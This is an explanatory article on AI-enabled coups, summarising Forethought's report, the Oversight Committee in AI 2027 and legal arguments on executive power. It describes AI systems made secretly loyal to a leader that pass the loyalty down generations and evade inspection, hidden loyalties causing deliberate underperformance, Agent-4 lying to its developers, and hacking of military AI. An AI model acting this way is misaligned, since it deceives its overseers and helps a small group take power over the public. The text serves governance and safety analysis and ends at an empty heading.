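# AI-enabled coups: how advanced AI could let a small group seize power

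## What an AI-enabled coup is, and the Oversight Committee in AI 2027

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence. The idea is part of a wider debate about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field. Much of that debate concerns AI that escapes human control. People who worry about AI-enabled coups are instead concerned that AI will follow orders and that whoever gives those orders will use it to take over a country.

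The main treatment comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) name three likely kinds of plotter: heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of AI projects (the companies or government programmes that develop the most capable systems). They think such a coup could happen in an established democracy. They have in mind AI well beyond what existed when they wrote. It could outdo top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and run robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. They make no claim about how many people would want to seize a state this way, and in the versions they find most plausible, the eventual coup leader starts out wanting something much more modest.

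In an ordinary coup, a group inside the state, most often army officers, takes over the government by force or the threat of force. The group rarely needs the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Democratic backsliding can concentrate power in a similar way, but more slowly. A head of state works within the political system to gradually remove checks on the office, such as courts and electoral rules. In the extreme case, this becomes an executive coup. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and few democracies backslide all the way to dictatorship.

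### The people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Troops can stay in their barracks, civil servants can stall or leak information, and workers can strike. Someone plotting a coup therefore has to recruit people, and any recruit might back out or inform on the plot.

No constitution contains this check, and it often fails, as when soldiers fire on crowds. But it means that a seizure of power needs a minimum number of people to go along with it, as does any large undertaking. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Somebody had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable.

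AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers would let someone seize power without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could lead to a coup: an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the strongest systems. After the coup, a general strike would have little force if machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who helped, which no past dictator could do because they needed people to command their guards.

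### Takeover, drift and concentration

In an AI takeover, unlike an AI-enabled coup, AI systems seize power for their own ends, against the wishes of all humans. Perfect alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, would prevent a takeover but not a coup. It might even make a coup more tempting, because plotters would have less reason to fear that the AI systems would turn on them.

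The two risks can overlap. Davidson and colleagues argue that people might stage a coup without realizing that their AI systems are only pretending to be aligned, succeed for a while, and then lose power to those systems. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that the attempt itself gives misaligned systems an opportunity, because anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other humans to control it. The same contributor granted that if the AI took a country and then handed it back to the person who gave the order, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

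Gradual disempowerment, a term from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, can happen without anyone plotting to seize power. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and institutions that heeded people because they relied on them no longer have to. According to 80,000 Hours, for example, if AI companies came to provide the vast majority of government revenue, a government would lose its self-interested reason to keep citizens healthy and content, even if elections continued. This loss of dependence on people also makes a coup easier, but in a coup somebody exploits it deliberately. Catching conspirators therefore would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

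Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds vast unchecked power over everyone else, however it got there. A coup is one way this could happen. It could also happen if a company grew richer than the rest of the world combined, or if most people lost the ability to understand what is going on and organise against it. A successful coup wouldn't guarantee extreme power concentration, since no single government today makes all the important decisions. But Davidson and colleagues think a coup in whichever country leads in AI could end with the coup's leaders controlling the rest of the world too.

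### Whom an aligned AI obeys

Daniel Kokotajlo stated the worry in its simplest form when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He founded and runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. He previously worked at OpenAI, and when he resigned in 2024 he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which at the time meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. His argument in the interview was as follows.

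Huge training runs in huge data centres produce better AI than small ones, so unless governments coordinate to prevent it, Kokotajlo expects one to five companies to own the leading systems, possibly in partnership with their governments. Each company would train one to three top models and run a million copies of each. Once the models are superintelligent, that leaves "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything, from what the robot armies do to what people hear from their phones. Unlike human conscripts, copies of one model share the dispositions its training produced, so if one copy will carry out an order, the rest very probably will too.

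Kokotajlo says nobody currently decides what those few minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. If it were solved, so that developers could write down a set of values and reliably instil them through training, he says, "I guess the CEO gets to decide." He estimates that between one and a hundred people would make the decision. They would not need anyone else's cooperation, whereas past dictators needed a population to fill the army and run the factories.

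By July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo had made the argument more specific. He now put the number of companies at between one and three, and he divided the question of control into three parts: who gives orders to the AI workforce, who chooses its values, and who decides which tasks it will refuse to do for ordinary users. He saw the beginnings of a struggle over this control between AI companies and the United States government, and thought that either winner would hold far too much power. He argued that superintelligence would be useful in a domestic political fight, unlike nuclear weapons, since a president cannot become dictator by threatening to bomb the country's own cities. Once superintelligence commanded a robot army, the police and the armed services would no longer hold the real force in the country. Kokotajlo said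 that the AI of mid-2026 was very far from this, but guessed that the existing trajectory would lead there in a couple of years.

Several of these steps are disputed forecasts. The middle step is better supported because it nearly follows from the definition of alignment, which says that a system pursues the intended goals but leaves open whose intentions count. The step from a few models to a few *people* is weaker. Kokotajlo concedes that ten AIs could still answer to everybody if a universal vote determined their values. So the argument also depends on nobody having built such a process by the time it matters. His later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is partly an attempt to allow time to build one. His best-known work describes in detail what people might build instead if they were in a hurry.

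### The Oversight Committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival close behind it. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. The story has two endings. In one, misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in charge, which raises the question of which humans hold power.

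The committee starts as a response to a scandal. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and how powerful a private company has become, so it sets up an "Oversight Committee", a joint management body made up of several government employees and the company's leaders. It does this by expanding an existing contract with OpenBrain, without involving Congress. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea when employees protest.

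The committee's first big decision is whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and extinction follows. In the other, two members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain gathers proof that Agent-4 has been lying, shuts it down, and builds a weaker successor, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. The delay costs OpenBrain much of its lead. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power goes from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives accept this without lawsuits, and get places in the merged project in return.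 The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, the President among them. That makes ten to twenty people. (The video summary that 80,000 Hours plays in its 2025 interview puts ten in control at the end, which fits the October vote better than the enlarged committee.)

This group then has to settle whom the AI obeys. OpenBrain has a model spec, a document stating how its systems should behave, which it trains them to follow. The Spec had been vague about the chain of command, though it seemed to stop at the company's leadership. As Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, an aligned AI "will follow human orders—but which humans?" The committee's answer has several parts:

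- Orders from project leaders override orders from anyone else in the project, and orders that the committee has formally approved override those of any individual leader.
- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee.
- The AI systems should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems.
- Every member, with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all interactions with the models, apart from those of ordinary consumers.

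These rules are a sensible way to protect the members from one another, but they offer very little protection to anyone else. "Unapproved" means not approved by the committee, and no court or legislature has any role in the process.

The committee's members need protection from one another. Some of them, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "are fantasizing about taking over the world", though they would not use those words even in private. An executive thinks the President may soon decree that the AI be loyal to him personally, so someone had better act first. The President thinks nobody voted for the chief executive. A few executives and security staff could write a secret loyalty into the Spec, so that the AI would serve them while appearing to serve the company and the government, but nobody does. Some of those in a position to act are decent people. Others fear that their allies would back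 out or that the AI would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment team that is saving their lives. Safer-1's readable reasoning would also make a hidden loyalty much easier to find. Much of what restrains them is their dependence on other people. That dependence fades as AI takes over more of the work, and the most ambitious decide to wait.

The committee's main test is the 2028 election. By March the current model, Safer-3, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members do not all support the same candidate, and no one can consult the model in secret because the logs are shared. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle if they did not. By September OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4. The committee includes the President and several allies but few supporters of the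 opposition candidate. Even so, enough members vote for a fair election (AI 2027 gives no count for this vote) that the AI helps both sides in "mostly-symmetric ways".

The word "mostly" matters because in May the government's project had released a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. Those instructions are hard to reconcile with a fair election in which the administration's handling of AI is the main issue. When voters ask the Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, who controls the AI, he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in control. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily in November.

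Life is then pleasant for most people. New treatments cure diseases, and a basic income ends poverty. In 2030 the American and Chinese AI systems overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that they have planned for years, and democratic elections follow. This is the only coup that the main story describes in any detail. In the United States, even the richest tycoon ranks below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

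Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this arrangement can last. In an appendix on who rules the future, they describe two ways it might end, both of which they consider plausible. The committee might split, with some members going to the press or to Congress, and control might then spread to more people until the public held it again. Or the members might purge anyone who objected and keep their power. Some would have past crimes to hide from superintelligent investigators, and all of them could ask the AI for a low-risk, non-violent plan that kept up the appearance of democracy. If they did this, they could probably hold power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that the real struggle would have happened in 2028, and that by 2030 the members would know the result even if nobody outside the committee did.

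Kokotajlo and colleagues state in two appendices that they do not recommend the slowdown ending. They wrote it by looking for a small change to the story that would plausibly leave humans in control. It relies on luck, on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it was "an incredibly terrifying path for humanity to follow", and added that a significant group of people at the AI companies were aiming for something like it.

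The committee rests on unsettlingly ordinary paperwork: a contract, a decades-old statute that nobody challenges in court, and a set of internal rules. Ten to twenty people can end up beyond anyone's control without anyone in Washington staging a coup. The committee allows an election to go ahead, and it is mostly fair because enough members voted for that, though they could have voted otherwise. Congress could still matter if the members fell out, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could not do much against a united committee whose AI is already used throughout government, industry and the military.

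## How AI could replace the people a coup needs

In *AI 2027*, the most ambitious members of the Oversight Committee hold back as long as they depend on other people. Davidson and colleagues (2025) explain how that dependence could end, starting with how much labour AI might supply.

### The labour supply in 2030

Davidson and colleagues think that by 2030 a leading AI company could probably afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that works as well as a person. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours the average American works. The company would then control the equivalent of about 5 to 50 billion human workers.

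This holds only if AI can get as much work as the human brain does out of the same number of arithmetic operations. Nobody knows how many operations a second would match a brain. Davidson and colleagues use estimates from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion, a ten-thousandfold range, and a footnote gives the corresponding range for the AI workforce as 5 million to 50 billion. A workforce of billions therefore assumes an estimate near the low end. About 20 million people do research and development worldwide, so an AI workforce of 5 million would be formidable but would not outnumber them.

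More skilled AI workers could get more work done. Davidson and his co-authors cite research in which a worker three standard deviations above the middle produces about 25 times as much as the median worker, and a company could run as many copies of its best AI worker as its chips allowed. Speed could also help, since a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, does 30 eight-hour days of human thinking in a day. But faster copies need more computing power, so the company could run fewer of them on the same chips.

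A coup also needs physical work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They concede that robots will need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Their more worrying point is that once AI can do the research that improves AI, it might become skilled at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion at about the same time. That would leave little chance to learn from the first of these skills before facing the rest.

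### Openly loyal AI

A large AI workforce can replace the people a coup needs only if it obeys whoever is attempting the coup. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law and ordinary ethical norms, especially in the armed forces, where scrutiny will be close. But they fear that leaders will still get systems loyal only to them.

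One reason AI might be built to obey a leader is that leaders already have the authority to ask for it. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can make a respectable case that military robots should obey the commander. A chief executive has wide latitude over how the company runs. Either might want obedient AI without plotting a coup, because obedient staff are useful every day. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says that American law might already allow robots that follow the president's orders. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which deliberately limits a president's control of the military. But the Constitution makes no provision for a robot army, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one.

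The law is also hard to turn into instructions. Today's military AI follows orders, and human operators are responsible for keeping those orders legal. Without the operators, the software would have to judge legality itself, and stopping a coup would sometimes mean refusing an order that a general insisted was lawful. Davidson and colleagues doubt that people will trust it to do so. Developers might instead make it follow the letter of the law. A commander could then use powerful AI advisers to search for a loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the armed forces buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

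In a crisis, officials who see a rival automating its forces may decide that a badly tested automated chain of command is less dangerous than falling behind. A warning about coups will sound speculative next to a warning about losing a war. This is probably the most persuasive of the reasons, because it requires only that officials be frightened and short of time.

### Hidden loyalty and how it spreads

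A company's leaders have no right to command an army, so they would have to hide any loyalty to themselves that they built into military AI. A secretly loyal system works like a spy, but spies have to be recruited one at a time, whereas an entire AI workforce could inherit its loyalty from a few compromised systems.

Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could pass secret loyalties from one generation of AI systems to the next. The executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that are openly obedient, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. No other human needs to know about this or any later step. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one it designs, until a later generation is designing or running military equipment.

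Even a thorough inspection when the armed forces buy a system might come too late. The decisive tampering could have happened several AI generations earlier, inside a company, and the compromised systems would have had a long time to prepare for the inspection. If one AI project were far ahead of everyone else, it might also be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own products.

Davidson told AXRP that he strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can successfully hide goals of their own. A system hiding its own goals would have to guess what the tests were and when to act, whereas someone building a secretly loyal system would have a million capable assistants with access to the tests, working out how to train it to pass them. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that those assistants are obedient, so secret loyalty is easiest to build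 for someone who already has AI systems with singular loyalty.

### Access for a very few

Davidson and colleagues think that if everyone had equally strong AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other people could use their own AI to resist. But they expect fewer AI projects to remain at the frontier, and fewer people inside each project to have access to its best systems.

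Rising costs are the plainest reason to expect fewer frontier AI projects. When Davidson and colleagues published their report, the cost of developing a frontier system was growing about two and a half times a year, and they expected the largest training run to cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments might also merge projects for security, and a commission of the US Congress had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, so poorer groups could often copy the leaders a year or two later. One dataset of the most expensive models lists four groups for the two decades to 2020 and more than twenty since. Davidson and colleagues report this opposing evidence but judge it weaker than the pressures toward fewer projects.

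Much of their confidence comes from the idea that an intelligence explosion would magnify a lead. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the top few companies have been within months of one another for the last couple of years, but that when AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that two companies are three months apart and both improve at the normal pace. On 1 January the leader automates its research, which makes its progress ten times faster. By 1 April it has made thirty months' worth of normal progress, while its rival has only just reached the point where the leader stood on 1 January. The rival is still three months behind by the calendar, but its capabilities are now thirty months of normal progress behind. If the rival also speeds up tenfold from that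 day, the gap stays the same size. If automation had only doubled each company's pace, the gap would have been six months.

Davidson forecasts progress on a similar scale. He thinks there is a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. That would average nine times the normal pace. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT.

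Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead of its rivals at the right moment would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The police and the armed forces might then have to rely on that company for protection, even against its own products. If its AI answered to the company's chief executive, she writes, the effect would be much like having foreign double agents run the American government.

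People disagree sharply about how quickly a lead in software would become a lead in weapons. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a companion piece by Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, describes the range of views. On the fastest view, superintelligence needs only months, or even days, to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries, so a six-month lead in AI could mean a lead of centuries in weapons. On a slower view, AI has to automate the factories and supply chains behind AI before progress speeds up sharply, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect no such acceleration. If they are right, a three-month lead stays a three-month lead, and exclusive access is worth much less to a plotter.

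Access to the best models could also narrow inside the leading company for ordinary reasons. In 2025, many employees could use versions of their company's models with few safety restrictions, and the public got a weaker version some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to tighten employee access as the models become more dangerous. A sensible security policy would keep most staff from using a system that can design weapons, and companies will have fewer staff as AI takes over the research. Senior executives or government officials could cite these reasons to demand sole use of the best systems. In the extreme case, the only person with access to superintelligent AI would have millions of such advisers.

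### Project Prometheus

The report combines all of this in a short fictional story. A government brings its most advanced AI research together in Project Prometheus, whose director, Nathan Reeves, has very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

As Prometheus nears superintelligence, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does the engineering, and each generation of systems builds the same loyalty into the next. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because Prometheus is so far ahead of them. The armed forces install the company's products in drones, tanks and communications. When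 the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Each AI advantage helps Reeves gain the next. Human researchers would probably have refused to build a hidden loyalty, but his openly obedient AI systems build it for him. His exclusive access provides the plan and keeps the auditors too weak to uncover it, and the hidden loyalty gives him an army. Davidson and colleagues add that secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. A secretly loyal system could do its best work for the person it serves and underperform for everyone else, or give that person's opponents bad advice.

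Reeves starts out wanting to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, not to rule. At the decisive moment, he may well believe he is preventing a war, which makes him more believable than a villain would be. But his circumstances in the story make a coup easier. He runs the only project, nobody reviews what he asks his AI to do, and the armed forces buy everything from him. If there had been a second project of similar strength, someone outside could have tested his systems properly, and the army could have used one supplier's AI to watch the other's.

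### Six routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to seize power with military AI, alongside the two conventional ways, a military coup and backsliding. The routes they describe suit different plotters, and they do not present the list as complete.

| Route | What the plotter relies on | Whom it favours | Does it need an automated military? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Singular loyalty | Head of state, or senior officers | Yes |
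| Secret loyalty in military AI | Secret loyalty | Leaders of an AI project | Yes |
| Hacking of military AI | Exclusive access to hacking ability | Leaders of an AI project, or officials who control its best systems | Yes |
| Rapid, secret build-up of force | Exclusive access to weapons research | Leaders of an AI project, or officials who control it | No |
| Conventional military coup | Exclusive access, used to persuade and mislead | Senior officers | No |
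| Backsliding to an executive coup | Singular loyalty and exclusive access | Head of state | No |

An automated military here means one in which robots and drones can fully replace human soldiers. It need not make up the entire armed forces. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10% of a robot army to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers because programming robots to do nothing when the law is unclear seems cautious.

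The simplest route is a flawed command structure, in which the robots obey the head of state. The head of state can arrange this in public, perhaps legally, and doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist to plan the next steps. Davidson imagines a president who then shows as little force as possible, ignoring one check after another and using drones to disperse protesters. Because there is no secret for anyone to discover, the head of state has a large advantage over the chief executive of a company.

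A company has exclusive access to its own models from the start, whereas a president would have to interfere heavily in their development to get it. But the company has to keep the models' loyalty hidden, possibly for years. Davidson points out in the same interview that a new testing method could expose an old model if anyone had kept a copy, and that training records might survive. Military robots also wouldn't simply be copies of the company's chatbot, so the loyalty would have to survive the design of hundreds of different systems while contractors and the armed forces looked for faults. Davidson isn't sure this could be done.

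An attacker who can hack military systems does not need to build loyalty into them beforehand. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to take over enough of an army at once, implausible as that sounds. If AI from a single project designed most of the equipment in a hurry, the designs could share the same weaknesses. The attacker could also disable part of the force and would then need to control only the rest. In the paper's example, a president does this after the legislature opposes him, using hacking tools that his government has restricted to a few senior officials as a safety measure.

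The secret build-up is the only military AI route that works against a state whose forces are still human. A small group would use AI to develop and manufacture weapons without employing anyone who might inform on them. This route also depends most on disputed forecasts. Cotra finds it plausible that a company could threaten the US military this way if AI progress is fast enough. Davidson was less sure, telling AXRP it was basically unclear whether exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal AI throughout the state. He said the answer depended on whether one accepts the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. He expected a plotter to use the access mainly for advice on getting loyal systems installed.

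A conventional military coup still needs soldiers, and AI would help by changing what they believe. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers expect them to, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. This is why plotters have traditionally seized the radio station. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone with superior hacking ability could create the same expectation through the army's own communications. If officers all relied on one AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could make it advise all of them at once to join the coup.

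### Backsliding without the officials

A head of state needs officials to carry out democratic backsliding, even though it requires no robots or sudden seizure of power. Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI replacing those officials in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to strong AI would also get better political advice than any opponent, both on winning elections and on finding gaps in the constitution.

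Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks much of this is possible without AGI. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that American presidents have gathered power for generations, but human limitations have held them back. In his experience, nobody could really govern a bureaucracy of millions, with its scattered information and independent-minded civil servants. DiNapoli (2026), responding in the legal publication Lawfare, highlights his claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional."

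Rozenshtein's clearest example is law enforcement. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than anyone could enforce, so prosecutors and police choose their cases. Congress set harsh penalties assuming they would be selective. An AI system that detected every violation would remove the need to choose. A president could, for instance, order the government to pursue every visa overstay and say that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully required it. Davidson and colleagues are more worried about selective enforcement against political opponents. The two concerns are compatible, because a government that can detect everyone's offences can also choose whose to punish.

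He makes the same kind of argument about other powers. National emergencies used to end, but AI-assisted attacks from abroad could make one permanent, and the surveillance built in response to each attack would still be in place for the next. Until now, the cost of staff and airtime has limited the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. Military secrecy would cover AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain, and some of the systems' operations would finish in milliseconds, before Congress or a court could review them.

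Rozenshtein's last mechanism concerns the president's control over the people who carry out the work of the executive branch, whereas the others expand what a president can do. AI could apply the president's preferences directly to decisions throughout the branch, acting somewhat like a stand-in for the president's own judgement. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with him, calls such a system an "oracle". This comes very close to singular loyalty, and it would come about through ordinary administration.

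He insists that existing tools, or tools a few years away, could do all of this within current constitutional doctrine. But in May 2026, he and two co-authors acknowledged in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works. His mechanisms also fall short of a coup, since a president could use every one of them and still lose an election and leave office. But a president who had already used them to weaken Congress, the courts and the civil service would face much less resistance over whom the military's robots should obey.

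## Objections to each premise, and the replies

The case for worrying about AI-enabled coups depends on five premises:

1. AI will be able to do the work that a coup requires.
2. States will hand enough of their armed force over to AI.
3. Only a few people will have access to the strongest systems.
4. Other people will not notice the danger, or will not act in time.
5. The AI systems will obey the plotters.

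The five premises aren't independent, since fast AI progress would make several of them more likely at once, and some routes to power need only some of them. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 8% if each is 60% likely, would therefore understate the risk. A head of state whose robot army openly obeys him does not need better AI than everyone else has, and one who replaces electoral officials with loyal AI may not need a robot army, so a good objection to one premise tends to rule out only some routes.

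### Whether AI can do the work

The people raising the alarm are worried about future AI rather than existing systems. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that if AI never improved again, she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not.

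Davidson himself has given a good reason for doubt. Developers can train AI to write code or do mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't check a political plan this way, because it plays out over months among people who react to it. He told AXRP that he therefore expected strategic planning to come later than coding. He thought developers might get round this by drawing lessons from history, or by having AI practise in simulations and then in the real world, but nobody had shown him that this would work.

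Persuasion is easier to test, and the results from 2026 are mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than human experts (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that eight weeks of covert AI persuasion barely changed people's political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

Covert persuasion is closer to what a secretly loyal assistant would do to its users, so the second result counts against a slow campaign of hidden propaganda. Neither study tested what a military coup needs most, which is for soldiers to believe that everyone else has already switched sides. Soldiers can believe this without changing their political opinions.

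### Whether states will hand force over to AI

Armies are slow to change their equipment, and in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that they will adopt AI any faster. As a company commander in the US Army, he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and power grid. People operate the equipment, guards and locks protect it, and most of it has no internet connection. Even the drones that the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

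Steckler thinks it is misguided to assume that rivalry with other countries will suddenly make the US military irreversibly dependent on AI, because the military is huge and has a poor record of replacing old technology. It has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

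His argument is aimed at AI takeover, and only this part of it also applies to coups. Much of the rest concerns machines that have to defeat or deter the armed forces from outside, whereas a president or a general already commands those forces.

A plotter may not need most of those 2 million troops either, since a few battalions have sufficed for past coups. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson how a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson answered that it couldn't if the larger group all knew they were on the same side. But soldiers who privately support the old government may not know what the others think, and asking is dangerous. If one tenth of the army appears to have won and nobody contradicts it, the rest may fall in line behind a leader they dislike. By this reasoning, a limited number of robots in the right place could matter more than hundreds of bases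 overseas.

One weakness of the comparison with past coups is that the small coups that succeeded mostly took place in countries without robust democracies. Davidson says that American military personnel are very loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect one another to be, so a president asking them to actively help with a coup would be making "a really, really tall ask." A small robot force would have to make them stop expecting that loyalty from one another, after they had relied on it throughout their careers.

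Cotra still expects automation, because armies will eventually need AI to protect them from other countries' AI-run armies, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If so, Steckler's examples are better evidence of when armies will automate than of whether they will, since the Pentagon did get rid of the floppy disks. But as long as people still operate the weapons, a plotter has to persuade them, and the fastest coup scenarios leave very few years for that to change.

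### Whether access will narrow to a few people

Several companies make AI of nearly the same quality. Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" in June 2026. In November, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. One of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November. If the gaps stay this small, anyone planning a coup will face opponents with AI about as good as their own.

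But those comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues had predicted that safety would become a respectable reason for restricting access, and these employees were giving that reason in good faith. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

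The same thing happened in December with a discovery about cryptography. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and restricted access to the findings. The National Security Agency asked them to pause the research and also wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (Digg, 2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

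Withholding such findings is sensible, but it leaves very few people knowing something of great value. However, two rival companies made their discoveries separately, so neither had a monopoly, and the government also knew. A plotter in either company would have had an advantage over the public, but not obviously over the other company. Mowshowitz (2026) also sees a benefit in American companies' closed models having a large lead. He writes in *AI #197* that some discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences, especially without that lead.

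Another comparison is with arms makers, which have long built weapons that could overthrow a government. Davidson knew of no case in which one had used its own weapons to do so, and he gave AXRP two explanations. The weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the armed forces and loyal to the law, and several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. Suppliers would still have to conspire unless one company's AI designed most of the equipment, which competition in 2026 makes less likely.

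Much therefore depends on whether AI research is about to speed up enough to turn a lead of months into a much larger one. The evidence conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

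Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project (2026), went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and shortened its forecasts largely for that reason.

Both findings can be correct, since one laboratory may be ahead of another in automating its work. That would be bad news, because uneven acceleration would end the present near-tie. But an estimate for one laboratory is weak evidence for forecasts about the whole field. At the end of 2026, access to the very best systems had narrowed to the staff of a few companies, but not to one company or a few individuals.

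### Whether anyone will notice and act in time

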